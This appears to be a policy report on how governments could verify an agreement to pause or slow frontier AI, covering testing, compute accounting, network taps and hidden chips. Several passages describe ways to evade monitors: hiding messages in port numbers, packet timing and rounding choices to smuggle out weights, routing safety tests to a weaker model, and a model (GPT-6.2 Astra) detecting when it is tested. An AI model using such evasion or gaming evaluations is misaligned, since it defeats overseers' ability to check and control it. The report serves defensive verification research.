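One OpenAI model always failed AISI's Zero Energy hacking tests, and a later one always passed them. If a treaty had banned models that could pass, the older model's failures would have given no warning, and the newer model would have broken the limit before anyone tested it. Negotiators could set the limit well below the dangerous level, and testers could examine a model during training and stop the training when the model came close to the limit. But testers would need access to the training run and the power to halt it, which many governments and companies would resist almost as strongly as a limit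 on computing.

Tests before release might be easier to agree on, since both Washington and Beijing have shown some interest in them. Each country would promise that no developer on its territory could release a frontier model until a government body had tested it for agreed dangers. Neither country is likely to give the other an unreleased model, so each would probably test its own models and share its methods and perhaps a summary of the results. The treaty would also have to specify which results block a release, something Burnham's guardrail on independent checks does not do.

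This kind of limit does not cover anything that happens before release, including internal use and theft. To address this, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Testing before release would do the most good for open-weight models, but China would least want to restrict those.

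### Slower development

Amodei's September essay proposes "pacing", or slowing the improvement of AI models without stopping it. He says AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Amodei also wants AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement. He wants governments to help, because some of this coordination would be legally difficult, and he wants democracies to seek an agreement with China.

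Amodei (2026) was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

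The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model.

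The rest of the world gained much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The delay affects one stage of Anthropic's work, while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

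Requiring a wait before using each new AI model for research would do more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. They found that a 14-day wait each time would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are rough at best, because they depend on one model of a process that nobody has seen run to its end.

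They are still a problem for Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait gains about 120 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months for every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85.

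Others object to letting a company set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's speed tends to benefit whoever is ahead. Amodei's proposed law partly answers this objection, because legislators would set the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond any federal law, but thinks that Anthropic makes its competitors race faster by trying to lead. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards.

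The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are too great to forgo, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown, possibly modelled on the draft by Scher and his colleagues. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

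Amodei's numbers partly support Lifland. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless export controls widen that lead, the United States could not slow down that much and stay ahead without China slowing down too.

China might accept a slowdown more easily than a halt, since neither country would have to give up its next model for good. But a slowdown would not be much easier to verify because, as Barnett points out, governments would need largely the same system for monitoring chips and training to slow AI development as to stop it.

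## Checking declared data centres

Whether governments wanted to halt AI development or only slow it down, inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a known data centre had been doing. Counting the chips is fairly easy, but finding out what they computed is much harder, because a rack answering customers' questions looks the same to a visitor as one training a banned model. The company also has good reasons not to let a foreign official read its code or copy its model weights.

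### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues studied this problem for RAND, an American research organisation, and tried out their ideas on 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. In their scheme, a company first declares which AI chips it owns and what it has used them for, including the models, data and code involved. It could then cheat in four ways.

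A country could lie about a job, for example by describing a training run as ordinary chatbot traffic. It could describe a job truthfully and hope nobody noticed that the job broke the rules, perhaps because the training data included banned genetic sequences. It could run an undeclared job on declared chips. Or it could use undeclared chips, which checks at the known sites would not reveal.

Inspectors need different evidence for each kind of cheating. To catch a lie about a job, they can repeat part of the job. If the company has described a banned job accurately, they have to test the model or examine the data. To catch a job the company didn't declare, they need to know how much work the chips did in total.

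### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it would catch a cheat | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of the models, data and code it has run | Early versions on some chips, which skilled attackers can probably break | Designs that rivals trust, built into new chips |
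| Network taps | Devices on the cables sample the data that passes between chips, or in and out of the building | Taps for ordinary networks | Taps for the fastest links between AI chips; software that can tell from the data what the chips did |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use or heat, and inspectors compare the readings with the declared jobs | Power meters | Tamper-proof enclosures; a reliable way to convert power into operations |
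| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Programmes in other fields | Regular, protected contact between AI staff and inspectors |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Long practice in other fields | Evidence that interviews work against a well-prepared team |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Large agencies in several countries | A way to convince other countries without exposing sources |

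The chip features would be the most precise, because with every other layer inspectors have to infer from outside what a chip did. With "secure boot", a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version, and that software could then log every job. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it.

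These features have a poor security record, though. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid much of this difficulty, because engineers can attach them to existing chips and both governments can take sample devices apart to look for hidden functions. But the fastest links between AI chips carry so much data that a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about a second, so it could keep only a small random sample. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to take such a sample and confirm that the chips ran only the declared job. Precise readings might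 also need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be about 18%. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore use a small group that it had vetted and could watch. It would also need fewer people than OpenAI needed to build GPT-4, since AI now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

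The case for several layers is that a cheat has to get past all of them. In the earlier example of a state that thinks a secret lead in AI would be decisive, the chance of detection had to exceed five sixths, or about 83%. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would be enough, because together they would catch 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. Baker and colleagues think the human and technical layers would strengthen each other, because anyone who designs a way to fool a chip might talk. But layers can also fail together. The whistleblower programme and the interviews would both be less likely to expose a military project with 20 loyal engineers, because few people would know about it and they would be unlikely to talk.

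### Re-running a sample

Under the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, the company near Cardiff could run an existing chatbot on its 2,000 chips if inspectors could confirm that it wasn't training. They could do much of this by recording the building's data traffic and repeating a random sample of the work:

1. A device on the cable computes a "hash" of each batch of data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash.
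2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. The company has now committed itself to one version of events, because it can't later produce different data that give the same hash.
3. Some weeks later the inspectors choose a few hashes at random. For each one, the company has to send the original questions and answers, along with the model and its settings, to a separate group of computers that both sides trust.
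4. Those computers check the data against the hash, run the model again on the same questions and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.
5. The computers report whether everything matched. Nothing else leaves the room.

If the company had used half its chips to train a new model while claiming that all of them were serving customers, it would have to invent enough questions and answers to account for those chips' time. If it made up the answers without running the declared model, the second run would probably show that they were fake.

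The inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. When 5% are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company, however many records there are.

The trusted computers have to satisfy both the inspectors and the company, who don't trust each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they know the results are genuine, while the company controls the room. The company's staff check that nobody carries out a storage device, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. The weights and code go in, and only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. This protects the company much better than the draft treaty's approval process for new training, in which the technical body's staff would see the company's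 data.

A similar method works for training. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors choose two neighbouring copies and repeat the training between them. A company could cheat in several ways. It could join pieces of two different training runs, and inspectors who sampled at random would probably miss the join. It could also hide finished weights in the training data and write code that copied them out.

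Inspectors could respond by making the company train on its data in a random order it can't choose, and by checking that each saved copy of the model fits the most recent data best, as a genuinely trained model should. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and Baker and colleagues concede that someone may invent an attack that gets round them.

Honest companies could also fail the test. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they do the steps of a calculation, so a second run may not exactly match the first. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a cheat can exploit to hide things.

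Other researchers are developing checks of this kind for ordinary customers who pay a company to train or run a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the customer re-runs blocks of the work inside secure hardware, several at once if necessary, and compares both the hashes and the numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by checking only a fraction of the nodes, the small units that make up a neural network. The researchers tried two natural ways of forging a record, and the test detected both.

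Rival states would need more than this. The Chinese government would not rely on an American chipmaker's secure hardware, even if a customer might. Two failed forgeries are also weak evidence that an intelligence agency with a few years and a large budget would fail.

### A recording device at the entrance

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) contains a design for the device in the first step. The "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world and hash all the data that passed through. The company could still train a banned model inside the building, but it would struggle to take the model out, or use the model's answers elsewhere, without leaving a record.

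The hardest part of the design was trust, because either government might hide a function in a processor that the other could not find. The researchers therefore avoided any processor that both sides must trust. Each side supplies some of the parts and watches what the other's parts do through optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables and contain no software to tamper with. The company gets a copy of every signal that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes.

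The device also has to remove hidden messages, which a company could encode in innocent-looking technical details. Every internet connection has a port number, for example, and choosing 5000 or 5001 can stand for a zero or a one. At 1,000 connections a second, a company could send about 10 megabytes of secret data a day this way. The device replaces such details with random numbers.

If one side chose those random numbers, it could also hide a message in them. So each side first commits to its own number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The gaps between data packets could also carry a message, so the device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

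Hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers too little data. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, an inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and then look up each of the company's hashes to read its output. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, which would make this kind of guessing impractical.

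They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported 0.1% of its records. For 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, the company would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of records a year, on drives that cost about €22.5 million in early 2026. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the estimate is based on very inefficient storage. Customers' objections may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since the company would have to keep their conversations for as long as the agreement required.

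Nobody had built the device when the paper came out. The researchers had only run a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. One cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have already built the main components at that speed, and that stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. They expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

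The largest remaining leak comes from the tolerance for rounding. When two words are almost equally likely to come next in a model's output, the company can choose between them to pass on a small amount of information, and inspectors can't distinguish that choice from a rounding difference. The researchers estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

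This assumes that the cluster works at full capacity and that the company controls all the output. A possible remedy is to make the model give exactly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Inspectors would then not need to allow for differences, and the leak would almost disappear. In April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published software that makes answers repeatable in this way, apparently without slowing the model down much.

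A company could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer broke off. That would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, roughly the length of a text message, which is too little to steal a model but enough to send a password or the answer to an important question.

The scheme also assumes that data can leave the building only through the device. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines, in a building owned by the company they suspect. The device does little about secret messages coming in.

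### Accounting for the chips' time

A device at the entrance says little about a job that stays inside, so inspectors would also want to know whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and that it uses them at 40% of their capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

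10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose the declared jobs account for 95% of this. The unexplained 5% is about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for a training run that breaks the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. To rule out such a run, the inspectors would have to account for all but 3.2% of the work. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for all but 0.3%. They would also have to add up the gaps across periods, because a company that hid 3% in each of two quarters could use both to train a single model that exceeds the cap.

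The 40% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Baker and colleagues cite studies in which utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If the company declared 40% but its engineers had secretly reached 45%, it would perform an extra 3.9 × 10^24 operations over 90 days, enough for nearly four training runs at the cap. Inspectors who counted only chips and hours would not detect the difference.

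Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with this. Inspectors could assume that every declared job ran as efficiently as possible, and ask questions if a job took longer. They could estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, though the same power can produce more or less computing depending on the job and even the temperature. Or they could compare the rise and fall in power use with the pattern expected from the declared job.

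Strict assumptions about efficiency would make some honest companies look guilty because their engineers were less skilled. Inspectors could help them improve, but if American experts taught a Chinese company to get more out of its chips, Washington would give away some of the advantage that its export controls protect. An unexplained gap of 5% should therefore lead to questions first, then to a closer investigation, and perhaps to a temporary shutdown of the cluster if the company had no good answer.

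The lower the cap, the more exact the accounts must be. If the cap were 10^26 instead of 10^24, this data centre could not reach it in 90 days even if it used every chip for one illegal run at 40% of capacity, so an unexplained 5% would hardly matter. The draft treaty's much lower cap requires far more accurate measurement than is currently possible from outside the chips. Baker and colleagues think external devices are most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing is acceptable. The acceptable amount will shrink as algorithms improve.

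Military data centres would be even harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the technical body use different methods at different sites, depending on each site's likelihood of running AI and its sensitivity for national security. Governments would probably insist on something like this, but it could mean lighter checks at the sites that rivals worry about most.

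### Why a rule on capabilities is harder to check

Inspectors can try to check a limit on training compute by reconstructing how much was used. Checking a rule against models that can help make a virus or break into a power grid requires testing what a model can do, and the result depends partly on who tests it.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A tester who gives it ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who gives it 200 has a 98% chance. Better instructions, extra tools or a little more training may also reveal an ability that a simple test misses. So although a success shows that a model has a dangerous ability, a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Negotiators would have to agree on how many attempts, which tools and how much money count as a fair test.

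Under a capability limit, companies would want their models to do badly in tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas they normally want them to do well in tests. Inspectors first have to check that they are testing the right model, because a company could write code that sends safety questions to a weaker one. They can compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the one that customers use, and re-run samples of real traffic. But even the right model may behave differently in a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra could usually detect when AISI was testing it.

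Secrecy is also harder to arrange. If the company sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to fail them, but if the questions are hidden, it can't be sure that the inspectors aren't using them to extract trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would keep the questions secret but allow only a very short result to leave the trusted computers. That works for a fixed set of questions with clear answers, but less well for a skilled tester who studies each reply before deciding what to ask next, since every reply reveals something about the model.

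An AI tester might help, because the inspectors could erase its memory afterwards, but both countries would have to trust it. Some tests are also hard to run inside a sealed room. For example, AISI's experiment on viral recovery needed human volunteers, because it measured how much a model helped people with no scientific training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The science of testing AI is so young, they wrote, that testers might be unable to confirm many important properties even if engineers solved the problems of security and of identifying the right model.

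Tests can still find dangers that nobody knew about. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But companies choose which models to submit to AISI, so they can hold back their most capable ones. A treaty that relied on tests would therefore need a right of access as well as better tests.

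### Pilots, money and time

AISI has already tried part of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential computing to protect the secrets involved in a safety test. It showed that some cooperation is possible when all the parties want the test to work. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current hardware, so the pilot doesn't show that the method would withstand a hostile state.

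Another British pilot is under way in Sheffield, where the company Amodo is building a system to verify inference. In August 2026 its head, Tom Milton, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that fewer than a dozen projects in the world were working on AI verification, with about 15 full-time engineers between them. He estimated that total spending on technical research aimed at international agreements was less than £15 million. That is about a third of what the chips in the imaginary data centre near Cardiff would cost. Milton admits that he is "talking our own book", since his company would benefit from more spending.

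The known grants are consistent with his estimate. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are secure devices that would sit beside AI chips and check what they do. They also mention $2 million to $10 million that a philanthropic organisation announced in 2025 for hardware of this kind, though only some of that money is for verification.

Milton wants AISI to set up a verification team and hold joint experiments with companies and other governments. AISI could begin by reviewing the Sheffield pilot and trying to disguise a training run as inference, which would cost little and might expose serious faults. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. That sum is 2% of the £500 million the Budget added for model testing and cyber defence.

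The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, also invites specialists in confidential computing, cryptography and verification to describe what they can offer. Some of the equipment needed to protect a data centre from thieves is also needed to prove to a foreign government what the centre has been used for.

It is uncertain how soon any of this could be ready. Baker and colleagues give no date. They think inventors should build and test the devices, and the best available attackers should then try to break them, before factories start mass production. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied would need years of research. But they thought inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, and engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor, for use with existing chips, in less than two years.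 Those two years have now passed, and Milton's count suggests that few people have been working on the problem.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only inference. Taps on the links between chips raise harder questions, such as whether the light signal would need boosting after a splitter divides it and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

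If governments signed an agreement before the equipment was ready, they would have to compensate by giving inspectors more access to data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as the most straightforward method and says governments could use it now, but it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The paper also cites an earlier study of AI audits, which found that the most demanding kind, with surprise visits and constant monitoring for deception, was "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

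Inspectors could also limit what chips can do by controlling the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry answers to customers' questions, because the answers are small. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a group would send only about one megabyte a second. But to train a large model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates that can be as big as the model itself. At one megabyte a second, a single one-terabyte update would take more than 11 days, and training needs thousands of updates.

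Inspectors could enforce a limit on communication between groups of chips without seeing any code, and engineers could probably implement it with small changes to existing equipment. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication. If they could make the updates 1,000 times smaller, each would take only about 17 minutes to send. A single group could also train a smaller model by itself. By the draft treaty's figures, a group of 128 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about three months. With a cap that low, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check what each one was doing several times a year.

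## Finding hidden chips and forbidden research

Inspectors could check every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a project that used undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that they concentrate on declared sites. (A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI runs on.) Governments would also have to bring every new chip under inspection and find any old ones that had been held back. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for old chips to fail first, because the fewer chips a dangerous model needs, the harder its site is to find. Forbidden research would be even harder to find.

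### What gives a large data centre away

The first place to look for hidden chips is in sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests collecting several years of records from chipmakers and distributors. These would help find even a secret military project, which probably bought its chips through traceable suppliers at some point. But a sales record identifies the buyer and doesn't necessarily show where the chips are now.

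Epoch AI catalogues large AI data centres by searching news reports and building permits, then studying satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land. Large sites open in stages over months or years, so outsiders usually have some warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Inspectors would therefore want their own images as well as a government's declaration.

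Epoch AI has documented 96 sites in this way. Including cooling, they could use more electricity than New York City does at its peak. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in the region at the equivalent of 123,000, but says only that its chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. From outside, analysts can estimate a site's size much better than they can tell who uses it or for what.

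Infrared images can help find data centres because a working one stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could have both kinds of satellite monitoring ready within a year, but doubted that images could distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Electricity is another clue, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and its transmission lines are visible from space.

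These clues weaken quickly as a site gets smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment seen from outside | What it could be confused with | Could outsiders find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Other very large data centres and factories | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, and some factories | Mostly |
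| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and many other buildings | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses | Hardly ever |

The boundary at 10,000 depends on a single study, in which a computer program that reads satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the table's figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

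Methods of searching for hidden chips differ in the access they need. A government can use satellites without asking anyone, but they work only for large sites. Satellite monitoring has a good legal precedent, because American and Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to watch the other with its own technology and forbade interference. A government needs permission to fly aircraft over another country, and a power company's help to see electricity records. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country.

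A hidden site would also be easier to find if it used Huawei's chips, because it would need roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the Huawei site has about 2.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by computing power, has about 0.85.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

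Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since reported that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now around 50 million.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed ownership of 71% of the world's AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An inspector could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips by checking the records of a few companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

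Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. The problem is the other 4.5 million, of which about 1.1 million had gone to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

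Small errors in the count also matter, as they do with plutonium. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers sales mainly from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and most of its figures could be wrong by half in either direction. Inspectors with access to the factories' records should do much better, but even with an error of only 5% they could miss a million of the 20.2 million chips.

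### Smuggled chips

Governments have done a poor job of keeping track of chips under existing export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%.

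The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of chips that went missing on the way to their declared buyers, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Much of the list is allegations that no court has ruled on. The second kind comes from journalists who counted dealers in China and asked how much they sold.

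China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap may be another sign that chips are being diverted. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, searched six months of government records and said its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

This record is discouraging, but it isn't a fair test of a treaty, because China doesn't forbid the sale of these chips and American officials have had to try to stop the trade without its help. The Chinese government may also already know about smuggled chips, and could declare them under an agreement. That would mean admitting to purchases that broke American law, so the United States might have to promise not to punish the buyers.

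### Following new chips

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where new advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or "pings". With a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Frankfurt, that would prove that the chip wasn't in China.

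The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

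The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law fears that tracking chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the police. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in that device. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it can't be read as requiring a kill switch. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because attackers could also exploit a flaw in a function that only reports a chip's location.

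Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill gives the government up to a year to impose the rule and describes inspections as "periodic", which need not mean unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the second point matters because a company with notice of a visit could have the right number of chips on display that day. Negotiators may include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text is due in December.

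Even a good system for tracking chips would help an AI treaty only a little. A ping can show which part of the world a chip is in but can't identify the building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist tampering. China would also have no reason to trust a system that reported to the American government. The two countries would need a shared register, like the one in the draft treaty, and inspectors who could check it on site.

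### A hundred thousand chips or four dozen

The table compares a large training site with a cluster of 48 H100s, which would fit in a small room. It uses the price of $30,000 per chip given earlier and the draft treaty's assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed.

| | 100,000 H100s | 48 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $3 billion | $1.4 million |
| Power | About 100 MW | About 50 kW |
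| Time to perform 10^24 operations | 3 hours | 8 months |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 12 days | 67 years |

The small cluster is practically invisible, but also of little use for training a large model. Whether it matters depends on where an agreement sets its cap. At the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, the owner of 48 chips could train an illegal model in under a year. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27, which the same cluster would take centuries to reach.

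A site of nearly 10,000 chips, which satellites might miss, is more worrying. It would pass the lower cap in a little over a day but would need more than three years to reach the higher one. Satellites could therefore help greatly to enforce a high cap, while enforcing a low one would depend mostly on sales records and informants. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 600 times as many chips as the draft treaty's limit of 16 undeclared H100s.

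### How soon inspectors would have to find a site

Inspectors may need to find violations quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly make a weapon from it. An AI agreement would need its own deadline for detecting violations, based on how fast a secret project could get ahead.

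METR's measurements give a rough idea. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, it reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If everyone else stopped and a secret project kept up that pace for six months, its models could handle tasks

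2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

times as long. The best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the secret project would reach about 86. If inspectors found it after three months, the lead would be 1.8-fold, and after a year it would be tenfold.

This probably overstates what a secret project could do. The doubling time reflects the work of a whole industry with millions of chips, and a hidden team would have far fewer. If it progressed half as fast, six months would give it only a 1.8-fold lead. The length of the tasks an AI can do is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is.

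The deadline still makes the inspectors' job much harder. If the chance of detection had to exceed five sixths, as in the earlier example, inspectors would need a 26% chance of finding the site each month to reach that within six months. They could spot a large new site during construction, before any chips were running, but they would have no such warning if the site already existed when the agreement began.

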